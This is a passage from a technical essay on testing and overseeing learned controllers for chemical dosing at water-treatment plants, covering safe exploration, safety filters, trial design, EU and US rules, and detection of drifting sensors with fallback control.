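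Engineers can add measured outside conditions to the model. Berkenkamp and colleagues call these context variables and give a robot's battery level and the weather as examples. The model then assumes that similar doses in similar conditions have similar results. For a waterworks, temperature, raw-water turbidity and organic carbon would be obvious choices, but each added variable creates more combinations to test.

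The theory also assumes that the response stays the same over time. In the version with the full proof, the doses that engineers first listed as safe stay on the list whatever later readings show. The assumption is reasonable for a quadrotor over an afternoon, but a dose that is safe in January may not be safe during the spring melt, and sensor drift can make an unsafe dose look safe. A utility would need to discard old results as they age and recheck the starting doses, which the basic guarantee doesn't cover.

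Delay causes errors even when the incoming water stays the same. Suppose a lower dose will eventually raise turbidity from 0.17 to 0.35 NTU, but the software measures 0.26 NTU because only half of the change has appeared. It classes the dose as safe and may go lower still. *GoSafe* (2021) points out that earlier uses of SafeOpt to tune controllers considered only the controller's settings, not the state of the system. At a treatment plant, that state includes water that has been dosed but not yet filtered, and any coagulant that has built up on the membrane.

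*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) deals with part of this problem through an algorithm that enters a new state only if it can return safely to states it has already classified as safe. For a plant, this rule would exclude a dose that meets the turbidity limit today but clogs the membrane over several days. Engineers would need a model of clogging to apply the rule, and restoring the old dose can't bring back water that has already left the plant.

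### Safety filters and rooftop tanks

A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the equipment. It passes a safe action through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action. If the safe doses in the example run from 16 to 20 mg/L and the controller proposes 12, the filter sends 16. The filter works with any controller, including an untrained one, but someone first has to work out which actions are safe.

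Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, solved this for pumps that fill tanks on top of tall buildings. A learned controller saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap, but the tanks must hold enough water for emergencies such as fires. The researchers measured risk by how far the tank was from half full and how much power the pumps drew. They required the learned controller's total risk to stay within a set multiple of the risk a trusted baseline controller would have run:

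R ≤ (1 + λ) × R_baseline

If λ is 0.4, the learned controller may run up to 40% more risk than the baseline.

If the filter checked only the current total, the learned controller could use up its whole allowance and leave the tank at a level from which every possible action breaks the limit an hour later. The researchers therefore hold back a reserve, which grows with the square of the gap between the actual tank level and the level the baseline would have reached. They proved that this always leaves the baseline's own action available as a safe choice.

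Suppose the baseline's total risk is 100, which makes the allowance 140, and the reserve is 3 times the square of the difference in tank level, measured in cubic metres. One action would bring the learned controller's risk to 135 and leave the tank 2 cubic metres from the baseline's level. The reserve is then 3 × 2² = 12, and the filter rejects the action because the total of 147 exceeds the allowance. Another action would bring the risk to 134 and leave a difference of 1 cubic metre. The reserve is 3 and the total is 137, so the filter allows it.

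The researchers tested the method in simulation, using a year of demand for 20 buildings. They created the demand records from measurements at university residence halls, scaled up tenfold to represent high-rises. In a harder test, they added random noise to the demand. Lower risk scores are better:

| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst risk score | Worst risk score with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
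| Baseline | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned controller alone | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | $6,584 | 4.60 | 7.68 |
| Learned controller with filter, λ = 0.4 | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Learned controller with filter, λ = 0.8 | $6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |

The filtered controller never broke its limit. With λ at 0.4, it cut the baseline's energy cost by about 6%, compared with 16% for the learned controller alone, so enforcing the limit eliminated more than half of the saving. The controller using constrained reinforcement learning was trained to run no more risk than the baseline on average, but its worst score was more than twice the baseline's.

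The guarantee is relative to the baseline, however. Adding noise doubled the baseline's worst score, and the filtered controller's score rose with it while still meeting the constraint. A drinking-water limit of 0.3 NTU doesn't change with the baseline's performance, so a controller could meet the constraint and still exceed the limit.

Tanks are also much easier to predict than coagulation. The next level is the current level plus the water pumped in minus the water used, and a gauge measures the level directly. Yang and colleagues can therefore calculate what level the baseline would have reached. A similar filter for coagulant dosing would need to calculate the turbidity the water would have had at the operators' dose. This often can't be estimated from plant records, so the filter would need results from the experiments it is supposed to make safe.

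### Cooling systems as a precedent

Commercial cooling is a useful precedent because researchers have run this kind of experiment on working buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane in which software controlled the chilled-water plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Over three months at each site, the software cut energy use by about 9% at one and about 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 13% to the mixed-use building and describes the evidence as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

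Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed rules. Ten neural networks then predicted energy use and 24 quantities with limits, such as water temperature, over the next 15 minutes. The software discarded any combination whose average prediction plus one standard deviation across the networks broke a limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after penalising those for which the networks' predictions differed. In 5% of decisions, it instead favoured promising combinations with uncertain predictions, to learn from the results.

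The old rule-based controller stayed in place and took over automatically if the software found no acceptable action or broke a limit by more than the permitted amount. Staff could also switch the software off, and Trane had to turn it back on by hand.

The researchers alternated the two controllers daily and excluded data from the first two hours after each change. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, which is much fairer than comparing different years. A waterworks could use the same method, but it would need to exclude at least the first three hours, because organic carbon took that long to respond fully at Drayton Valley. Membrane clogging could still carry over from one day to the next.

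The trials also confirmed that a model can learn the wrong relationships from a fixed controller's records. The old controller often used the same settings, so the networks learned to ignore them and predict from the other readings. Their forecast error was still low, but Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. Choosing better inputs helped, but the networks still couldn't learn how the number of pumps affected energy use. The researchers solved this by training only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from the old one.

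Cooling was a more acceptable setting for the experiments than a waterworks would be. Most effects appeared within 5 to 15 minutes. The software was also allowed small breaches of the limits on readings, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the old controller did. A room that is slightly too warm for an hour is uncomfortable and people notice it, but they can't notice parasites in a glass of water.

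Faulty sensors were a problem in cooling too. At one site, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. The software learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47°F, which met the 45°F limit at the main sensor. If the main sensor had drifted instead, the software would have learned just as reliably to meet the wrong temperature. A dosing model would make the same mistake with a dirty turbidity sensor.

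The trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the software saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. A comparable trial at a water treatment plant would run in moderate conditions and miss most storms.

### Why 200 tests take 25 days

Cooling systems also produce data much faster than water treatment plants. Luo and colleagues collected about 300 samples a day and still called this very limiting. A treatment plant that waits three hours after each dose change gets eight samples a day.

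Suppose engineers want to test five doses in four kinds of water and repeat each test ten times:

5 × 4 × 10 = 200 tests

200 × 3 hours = 600 hours, or 25 days

Ten repeats of each dose is a modest number. If other causes make turbidity vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 NTU, the difference in average turbidity between two doses would still have a standard error of about 0.045 NTU.

The engineers also have to wait for the right kind of water. Each kind needs 50 tests, which take just over six days, but a storm that muddies the river for two days allows only 16. They would then have to wait for another storm, which might bring different water. SafeOpt can reduce the number of tests by using each result to learn about neighbouring doses and by skipping doses that are clearly too expensive, but it can't make the plant respond faster.

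### Keeping the test water out of the supply

A pilot plant such as Drayton Valley's avoids the main ethical problem because its treated water goes to the drain. Liu suggests repeating the main plant operators' doses on the pilot, which would give the agent a baseline to beat.

But a pilot differs from the main plant. Drayton Valley's pilot has smaller tanks and membranes, so it changes modes more often. It also has more sensors, and a policy that relies on them couldn't be used on the main plant without the same sensors. A pilot is better for finding dangerous doses and the general shape of the response than for choosing the exact dose at full scale.

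Many larger plants have parallel treatment trains, separate sets of tanks and filters fed by the same river. Engineers can test a dose on one train and keep the operators' dose on the others, much as RLCore compared two sets of membranes. But if the test water joins the supply, dilution can hide a failure. If one of four equal trains produces water with a turbidity of 0.5 NTU and the others produce water at 0.1 NTU, the mixture measures only 0.2 NTU. Any parasites that passed through the test train would still reach the public, so each train needs its own turbidity sensor and limit.

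Sending the test train's water to waste solves this, if the plant has spare capacity and somewhere to discharge the water. In a plant that treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour through four trains, the 25-day programme would discard

250 × 600 = 150,000 cubic metres

or a day's supply for a million people at 150 litres each. That may be reasonable for a few important tests, but not for continuous learning.

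A controller can be trained without using any water in a simulator built from records. Filipe, Bessa and colleagues took this approach in Lisbon in *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019), because their controller needed thousands of trials, which would have been impossible on real pumps. They used almost four years of records to model how pumping power affects outflow and how the tank level changes. The controller would train in the simulator first and then adjust to the real station.

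The main danger is that the controller learns to exploit the simulator's errors. An early version of the outflow model wrongly predicted that, in some ranges, more pump power would move less water. Filipe and colleagues warned that a controller would repeatedly exploit such errors. They simplified the model until outflow always rose with power, as it does in real pumps. They also had to drop records from when the tank was above its 7.2-metre alarm level, because a bypass made the flow readings wrong. The outflow model therefore had no data from the conditions that the alarm is meant to prevent.

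For coagulation, the simulator would also inherit any confounding in the records. The Alberta group's simulator instead replays what followed similar past moments. In Liu's description, it ends the run if nothing in the records is close enough. It therefore doesn't invent results for untried doses, but it can't show what those doses would do, so it is more useful for choosing a learning rate than for approving a dose.

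The remaining option is to make small changes around the operators' dose on the full-scale plant. This tests the real equipment and the current water. Because each change is small, it does little harm but also provides little information. In the earlier calculation, random changes of 0.5 mg/L took 50 days to give a precise estimate. The software also needs a limit on how far it can move from the operators' dose in total, because the Drayton Valley agent could cross its pump's whole range in a minute by taking small steps.

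A utility could combine these methods by using a pilot plant to find the doses to avoid, then confirming the useful ones with small changes on a single train that has its own sensors. The utility would still need to run separate tests during storms and algal blooms, and until it had done so, it would have good reason to let its operators set the dose in those conditions.

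## What tests and rules require before control is handed over

Dose experiments show how the water responds to particular doses, but before handing over control, a utility also needs to know how the controller will behave when it chooses doses hour after hour. Most published evidence comes from the weakest test, which measures forecast error on old records. The strongest test is a randomised comparison with usual control on the working plant, and none of the waterworks described so far has reported one.

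### Forecast error and how engineers split the data

Many engineers choose the held-back records for this test at random. That works when records are independent, but two turbidity readings taken a minute apart are nearly the same.

Jakovljevic, Charlin and Barbeau (2024), in *Applying recurrent neural networks and blocked cross-validation to model conventional drinking water*, measured the effect using one-minute readings from the Chomedey plant in Laval, near Montréal. Their networks used 30 minutes of readings to forecast the turbidity of clarified water over the next 15 minutes, so each example covered 45 minutes. Examples that start at 10:00 and 10:01 share 44 minutes of data, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Random splits also let a model train on readings from after the test period, which is impossible at a working plant.

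Blocked cross-validation keeps the records in order. The researchers cut three years of data into 14 blocks of about 11 weeks. They trained on the first block, used the second to decide when to stop training, and tested on the third. Then they trained on the first two blocks and tested on the fourth. They continued this way to the last block and averaged the 12 test errors.

The researchers checked all the models on a later year of data. Every recurrent network trained with a random split did worse in that year than in its own test. The best had an average error of 0.044 NTU, although networks of its type had scored 0.035 to 0.040 NTU in testing. With blocked validation, the test errors were close to the later ones. The random split made the recurrent networks look better than they were, but it did not produce worse ones, since the best network from blocked validation had an error of 0.045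 NTU. The researchers also tested simpler networks that don't treat the readings as a sequence. Several of those trained with a random split did poorly in the later year, while those from blocked validation all performed about equally well.

An average error also mixes ordinary periods with extreme ones. The later year was calm, while the training years included a flood in spring 2019. With blocked validation, some of the simpler networks had such large errors in the blocks containing the flood that their average test error rose noticeably. The average alone doesn't show whether a model is mediocre all the time or fails only in floods, so a utility should also look at the worst block. Because turbidity barely changes in 15 minutes on most days, the utility should also compare the model with a forecast that just repeats the latest reading. Jakovljevic and colleagues did not make this comparison.

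Measuring a model's forecast error on past records doesn't test whether it can control a plant, however engineers split the records into training and test sets. The researchers who built one turbidity forecasting model stress that it is not causal and suggest using it to warn operators that turbidity is about to rise. They think historical data alone is not enough to build a model of the optimal dose.

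### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate what another would have achieved. The simplest method, importance weighting, gives extra weight to the hours when operators happened to do what the new policy would have done:

V = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the turbidity that followed dose aᵢ in conditions xᵢ, and n is the number of records. μ is the probability that the operators would choose that dose in those conditions, and π is the probability that the new policy would.

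Suppose operators dosed a certain kind of water at 20 mg/L in 90% of hours and at 18 mg/L in the rest, and the new policy always doses it at 18 mg/L. Each hour at 18 mg/L gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each hour at 20 mg/L gets a weight of zero, so only 100 of 1,000 recorded hours count.

The method fails when operators never tried the proposed dose. Suppose the water is calm in 80% of hours, and the new policy picks a dose that operators sometimes used, with a result of 0.2 NTU. In storms it picks a dose that they never gave, and the result would be 1.0 NTU. The true average is

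0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36 NTU

Every storm record has a weight of zero, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 NTU, as if the storm water had come out perfectly clear. Engineers can detect this error by checking the average weight, which should be about 1 but here is only 0.8. More elaborate methods use an outcome model to predict the missing results, but those predictions are least reliable for doses that nobody gave.

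Treatment also depends on several doses in a row, so a stretch of records is useful only if it matches the new policy at every step. If operators chose the proposed dose half the time, all eight decisions in a stretch would match with probability (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. At eight decisions a day, one or two days a year would match.

The formula assumes that the readings include everything that influenced the operators and that engineers know μ. Operators don't record the probabilities of their choices, but software that adds random changes to the dose can log them exactly. Off-policy evaluation is therefore better suited to comparing small variations on a controller already running than to approving a plant's first controller.

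### Shadow running

In shadow running, the model receives live readings and software records the doses it proposes, while the plant keeps using its usual doses. This test exposes faults that don't show up in tests on cleaned-up records. Jakovljevic and colleagues removed about 10% of Chomedey's data before training because values were missing or looked wrong, but a controller on the live plant would have to set a dose at those times too.

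Shadow running also shows when the model's dose differs from the operators', but not which dose is better. If the model's output is 18 mg/L, the operators dose at 22 and the water settles to 0.4 NTU, that reading shows only the effect of 22 mg/L. Staff can learn more by jar-testing both doses on the same raw water whenever the gap is large. They should also run jar tests at some times when the doses match, because both can be wrong.

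A controller that uses feedback can look worse in shadow mode than it would in use. Suppose it raises the coagulant dose by 0.5 mg/L every hour that settled turbidity is above 0.5 NTU, but the operators accept 0.6 NTU. The proposed increases are never applied, so the turbidity doesn't fall, and after a day the proposed dose is 12 mg/L higher. In real control, the increases might have stopped after an hour or two. Engineers can avoid this by starting each calculation from the dose the plant actually used, but then they test single decisions instead of a sequence.

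### Simulators and their gap from real plants

A simulator can test whole sequences of control decisions. It can run the learned controller and the usual one on the same simulated inflow, and include floods and broken sensors without risk to anyone.

Wastewater researchers often test controllers on Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1 (BSM1), a simulated sewage works with five biological reactors and a settling tank. It includes two-week records of incoming sewage in dry, rainy and stormy weather, and standard scores for water quality and operating cost, so different teams can compare their results.

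BSM1 is simpler than a real plant. Its bacteria follow fixed equations at a constant temperature, its equipment doesn't wear out, and its scores leave out nitrous oxide. Good results in BSM1 are therefore only a reason to continue testing, though bad results are a reason to stop.

BSM1 has no coagulation or chlorination, so it can't test drinking-water dosing. A realistic substitute would be hard to build because, according to Jakovljevic and colleagues, no mathematical model yet predicts coagulation accurately from all the conditions that matter, especially in natural waters. Some wastewater engineers are combining known equations with learned ones. Yang, Rieger and colleagues describe Water Research Foundation project 5121, a project to test such a hybrid controller for nutrient removal at four full-scale sites.

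Simulators can also be used to test the connection between the model and the plant. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued with the backing of nine government agencies from seven countries, advises operators to start on equipment built for testing, move to more realistic tests with real control hardware in the loop, and use the working plant last. Connecting the real PLC to a simulated pump before the trial could have revealed that the Drayton Valley agent was changing the wrong setting.

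### Alternating two controllers on the same river

In the strongest test, the learned controller and the usual one take turns running the same plant in random order. This measures how the usual controller performs with this year's water, which a before-and-after comparison can't do. The cooling trials by DeepMind and Trane alternated controllers daily in this way.

Running the two controllers in a fixed order can coincide with the plant's own routine. If they swapped every 12 hours, for example, one of them would run every night, when demand is low. Engineers can instead divide the trial into pairs of neighbouring periods and toss a coin to decide which controller runs first in each pair, so that both treat similar water.

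The right length for a period depends on the plant's delays. The first hours of each period partly reflect the previous controller, so engineers should leave them out, which at Drayton Valley would mean about three hours. Longer periods waste less data but provide fewer comparisons. The number of periods matters more than the number of readings, because readings within a period resemble one another. If average turbidity varies between periods with a standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between the controllers after n periods is about

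2s / √n

With s at 0.1 NTU, reducing this to 0.02 NTU takes 100 periods:

| Length of period | Share of data left after dropping 3 hours | Time for 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% | 25 days |
| 12 hours | 75% | 50 days |
| 1 day | 88% | 100 days |
| 1 week | 98% | 700 days |

The table overstates the benefit of short periods, because several six-hour periods can fall within one storm and are then not independent. It also understates the benefit of long periods, since weekly averages vary less. One day is a reasonable choice for turbidity and organic carbon. It's too short for membrane clogging, which can take days to appear, so clogging caused by one controller could be attributed to the other. To measure clogging, a plant would need periods of several weeks or a separate set of membranes for each controller.

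To keep the comparison fair, engineers should decide beforehand how much worse the water may get, and attribute each hour's results to the controller that was scheduled to run, even if operators took over. If operators take over from the learned controller when the water is bad and engineers drop those hours, the comparison leaves out the learned controller's worst results.

The model should also stay frozen during the trial. If it keeps learning, the trial tests the learning procedure over those months, not the version that will run afterwards. Supporters of continual learning may think that is the right thing to test, but the result is harder to apply to a year when river conditions are different.

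### What a year without a failure shows

An alternating trial measures averages well but reveals little about rare failures. If a controller fails on any given day with probability p, and days are independent, the chance of 365 days without a failure is (1 − p)³⁶⁵. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean year can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/365) ≈ 0.8% a day

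That is about three failures a year. In an alternating trial, the learned controller runs only half the time, so after a year without failures, the upper limit on its chance of failure is 1.6% for each day it is in control.

Showing that a controller fails less than once a decade would take 30 years without a failure at one plant, or one year without a failure at each of 30 similar plants. The plants' records can be combined this way only if their failures are independent, which may not be true of plants that run the same software with the same type of sensor.

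Utilities can learn without waiting for failures by counting more common events, such as hours when turbidity passed an alarm level or the fallback controller took over. They can also create rare conditions on purpose. Jakovljevic and colleagues suggest testing poor-quality water and badly chosen doses in a pilot plant, which is much faster than waiting for those conditions to occur.

### A planned trial in California

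The Water Research Foundation's project 5385, announced in August 2026, will go through several of these stages. Carollo Engineers will lead the 24-month study of chloramine dosing by a learned model at a full-scale water reclamation plant (Carollo Engineers, 2026). Chloramines are disinfectants that form when chlorine reacts with ammonia, so the software will have to control the doses of both chemicals.

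The main measure is CT, the disinfectant concentration multiplied by the contact time. California requires at least 450 mg-min/L for recycled water, which a plant could reach with 5 mg/L for 90 minutes. The Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts' Pomona plant has typically kept CT well above the minimum. The team will build models of changes in flow and of how quickly the disinfectant decays, install more sensors, and run the system in shadow mode. It will then switch to automatic control under operators' supervision and lower CT in stages. The projected saving is $80,000 a year.

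Disinfection suits such a trial because sensors can measure the concentration and engineers can calculate the contact time. The study should be able to show whether the controller keeps CT above 450 while using less chemical. But lowering CT also reduces the safety margin. If the controller misses a surge in demand that uses up 40% of the disinfectant, a plant running at 900 would drop to 540, while one running at 600 would drop to 360, which is below 450. The lowest CT during the trial therefore matters more than the average savings.

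The announcement doesn't mention alternating between the new control and the old, and without this the saving will be hard to separate from the effects of changes in the sewage. The team also reports a 57% cut in blower energy from an earlier project at Pomona, but the same difficulty applies because the announcement doesn't explain the baseline.

### Drinking-water limits

Limits on water quality apply whether a person or a model sets the dose. For conventional filtration plants, US federal rules require the turbidity of the combined filtered water to be at or below 0.3 NTU in at least 95% of each month's measurements and never above 1 NTU. A plant that measures every four hours takes 180 measurements in a 30-day month, so nine of them, covering up to 36 hours, can exceed 0.3 NTU.

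Operators who aim for 0.1 NTU rarely need that allowance. A controller that minimises cost subject to the legal limit could use the allowance every month without breaking the rule. Compliance is therefore a minimum condition for handing over control, and a utility also needs its own stricter target.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the water supply. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

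It is unclear whether a dosing controller counts as a safety component. The amended definition, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety. Orrick explains that systems used solely for optimisation or efficiency are now excluded, unless their failure would endanger health. A serious underdose of coagulant can let parasites through the filters, so the law's wording seems to cover a coagulant controller even if the vendor sells it purely to save chemicals.

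McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, however, summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines as requiring that a system directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure to count as high-risk. That test seems poorly suited to water treatment, where a failure can make people ill without damaging the pipes. The utility must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive, so the same software could be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

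The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, includes an AI pressure sensor for drinking water and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, but no example of dosing. The closest example is from road traffic, where software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but software that only analyses traffic flow is not. By analogy, closed-loop dosing would be high-risk and an advisory dashboard would not, so utilities would have a legal reason to keep the model advisory.

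These duties don't apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining an older system could count as a substantial modification. The Act doesn't treat changes as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first conformity assessment, but an older system would have had no such assessment.

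Europe also does not yet have a full set of standards for testing high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act*, updated on 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard on quality management had appeared for these systems, and the others were still in development.

### Voluntary guidance and functional safety

The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary but more specific about control. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. They also advise considering whether an established technology would be enough before choosing AI. An ordinary dosing equation might be enough for a small plant with a stable source. The agencies don't specify how many days of testing are enough or what error is acceptable, so each utility has to decide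 both.

In August 2026, Carollo Engineers and its partners released a free AI and machine learning guide for plants that turn wastewater into drinking water (Water Online, *Carollo Engineers And Partners Release Artificial Intelligence And Machine Learning Guidebook*). Many of its principles also apply to conventional plants.

An international guideline, ISO 25288, is still a draft. Blue Dot Network says it is at the final approval stage, but *Guideline for smart drinking water service management integrating AI technology* (2026), the entry from the German standards body DIN, lists a July 2026 draft that was open for public comment until 6 October. The guideline covers the design, construction, operation and maintenance of smart drinking-water systems, including treatment plants, according to BSI's entry under the same title. Because it is a guideline, it is likely to offer recommendations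 rather than set a test that a controller must pass.

Functional-safety standards set numerical requirements for the equipment that protects against a failure. IEC 61508 is the general standard and IEC 61511 is the version for process industries. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would arise, then add protective functions until the remaining risk is tolerable. A protective function at safety integrity level 1 must fail less than once in every 10 times a hazard arises, and one at level 2 less than once in every 100.

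These functions can make up for much of what a trial can't show. Suppose a year-long trial without a dangerous dose still can't rule out three a year. A level 1 function that stops the dose and switches to the fallback controller would reduce that rate to less than 0.3 a year, and a level 2 function would reduce it to less than 0.03. Showing a rate below 0.03 by testing the learned controller alone would take 100 years without a dangerous dose. But the protective function must work independently of the controller, and it needs a sensor that can detect a dangerous dose.

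## Whether a failure would be noticed and stopped in time

Feedback control can make a faulty sensor hard to spot, because the controller keeps adjusting the plant until the reading looks normal.

### How a drifting sensor stays on target

Suppose a controller holds settled turbidity at 0.50 NTU, and each extra 1 mg/L of coagulant lowers turbidity by 0.1 NTU. A film builds up on the turbidity sensor, which reads another 0.05 NTU too low each week. Whenever the reading slips below 0.50, the controller cuts the dose to bring it back:

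| Week | Sensor error (NTU) | Dose (mg/L) | Reading (NTU) | True turbidity (NTU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 6 | −0.30 | 17 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

After six weeks the water is 60% cloudier, but the recorded turbidity hasn't changed. The plant is also using 15% less coagulant, which a utility could take as a saving rather than a sign of the fault.

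*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same problem in a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. The measured value is

reading = true value + f + noise

where f is the sensor fault. The controller brings the reading to the setpoint, so the true value settles at about the setpoint minus f. Here that is 0.50 − (−0.30) = 0.80 NTU.

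An ordinary PID controller would make the same mistake, but retraining a learned controller on those six weeks of records can make the mistake last longer.

Sensors in wastewater can drift within weeks. In *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations*, Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues (2021) report that an electrochemical oxygen sensor read about 1 mg/L too low after roughly a month without manual cleaning, and an optical one read about 1 mg/L too high after 14 days. Operators comparing one sensor of each type would see the readings move apart, but two sensors of the same type could drift together and still agree.

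### Comparing sensors with one another

*Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors* considers five kinds of sensor fault: a constant offset, a drift, a wrong gain, extra noise and a stuck value. Software can often detect a stuck or very noisy sensor from that sensor's readings alone, but it can't detect the drift in the table this way because the readings stay at the target.

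The dose has fallen although the raw water hasn't changed, which is evidence of the drift. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) uses this kind of mismatch to find faulty thermometers in heating and cooling systems. Chahine and Noura trained models on fault-free data to predict each temperature from the other readings, then looked for days when the prediction and the reading disagreed.

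The method perfectly separated faulty from normal operation on simulated data from a fan coil unit, which heats or cools a single room. It scored 1.0, where 0.5 is chance, while a standard statistical method scored 0.63 to 0.90. The simulated faults were fixed offsets of 2°C or 4°C, which are probably easier to detect than a slow drift.

A waterworks could use an outcome model in the same way. A frozen model with the correct dose effect would predict 0.80 NTU at 17 mg/L, and the difference from the sensor's reading of 0.50 NTU would reveal the fault. But a model whose forecasts barely depend on the dose would predict about 0.50 NTU, which matches the faulty reading. Confounded records can therefore make a model unreliable for monitoring as well as for control.

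### Detecting unfamiliar water

The sensors can also be right while the water is unlike anything in the model's training data. Software can detect some of this distribution shift by measuring how far a new set of readings, x, lies from the training average, μ:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The matrix Σ holds the variance of each reading and how the readings vary together. Suppose turbidity and conductivity usually move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.8, because rain muddies the river and dilutes its minerals. If turbidity is two standard deviations above average and conductivity is two below, the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 4.4. If both are two above, D² is 40. If ordinary readings follow a normal distribution, about 1% of pairs would have a D² above 9.2. An alarm set at that level would catch the second case, even though neither reading is unusual on its own.

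A shift detector can respond only to conditions that the plant measures. A new type of organic matter could arrive without changing either reading.

### Adding up small errors

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects errors that are too small to trigger an alarm individually but persist in one direction. Suppose staff measure turbidity each day with a separate handheld meter, and let e be the handheld reading minus the online one. The running total is

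S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − k)

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, h. The allowance, k, stops ordinary noise from building up. If the differences normally have a standard deviation of 0.04 NTU, common choices would be k = 0.02 (half a standard deviation) and h = 0.20 (five):

| Day | Difference, e (NTU) | Running total, S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
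| 4 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.24, alarm |

An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 0.12 NTU, would not have gone off all week. With these settings, CUSUM takes about ten days on average to detect a steady error of 0.04 NTU. It gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years, if the daily differences are independent and normally distributed.

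The choice of e matters more than the settings. If staff track the controller's forecast error against its own turbidity sensor, the total can stay near zero throughout the drift. The comparison has to use a measurement from outside the control loop, such as a handheld meter, a laboratory aluminium test or a jar test. That measurement should also be kept out of the controller's inputs, because otherwise the controller can start holding it on target too.

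Cleaning and recalibrating sensors can cause false alarms. *A Holistic Evaluation of Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* notes that recalibrating a sensor often makes its reading jump even though the water hasn't changed. Staff should log each recalibration and restart the sum that triggers the alarm, so that the jump doesn't set it off.

### A monitor tested on a laboratory plant

Kunze, Scheurenberg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing*, tested a monitor called CIVIC on a small water treatment plant at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. A predictive controller ran the pump and valves that moved water between tanks. CIVIC read the messages between the plant's PLC and the control computer. It compared how fast the water levels changed with how fast they should have, then labelled the plant's state normal, warning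 or error.

The researchers imitated a clogged pipe by partly closing a hand valve. They used five runs for each condition to set the monitor's thresholds, then tested the monitor on ten more. It made no mistakes when the tank started with the same 7.5 litres as in the earlier runs. When the tank started with 6.5 litres, it still caught every severe blockage and correctly labelled 95% of the mild ones. In its few mistakes, it always rated the condition as more serious than it was. The monitor did about as well when the researchers imitated a failing pump.

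The monitor checked the pipe only when the tank held more than 3 litres and the outlet valve was at least 80% open, and it checked the pump only near full speed. A fault at any other time could go unnoticed until those conditions returned. CIVIC measured water levels but not water quality, and it labelled faults without stopping anything.

### Limits, fallback and shutdown

PLC limits on the dose, and on how fast it can change, are the simplest protection. They work well against sudden errors but poorly against drift. In the example, the dose falls by 0.5 mg/L a week, so a limit of 1 mg/L an hour never takes effect. A minimum dose of 15 mg/L takes effect in week 10, when the true turbidity is already 1.0 NTU. A safety filter that relied on the same turbidity sensor would also fail to detect the drift.

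When a monitor raises an alarm, the PLC can switch to a fallback controller, such as a flow-paced dosing equation. The fallback must not depend on the sensor that failed. It should move steadily to the dose it calculates. Engineers often start a new controller from the current dose to avoid a sudden change, but in this case the current dose is the problem. A person should decide when to restore the learned controller, or the plant could keep switching between the two.

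Correcting the dose doesn't help water that is already in the tanks. If the clarifier and filters hold three hours of water, poorly treated water will keep coming through for about three hours. The plant can send it to waste or shut down. At its full capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day, K-water's Hwaseong plant would supply these volumes during different delays:

| Delay before the plant stops supplying the water | Water supplied (cubic metres) |
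|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,800 |
| 3 hours | 32,500 |
| 8 hours | 86,700 |
| 7 days, as in the CUSUM example | 1,820,000 |

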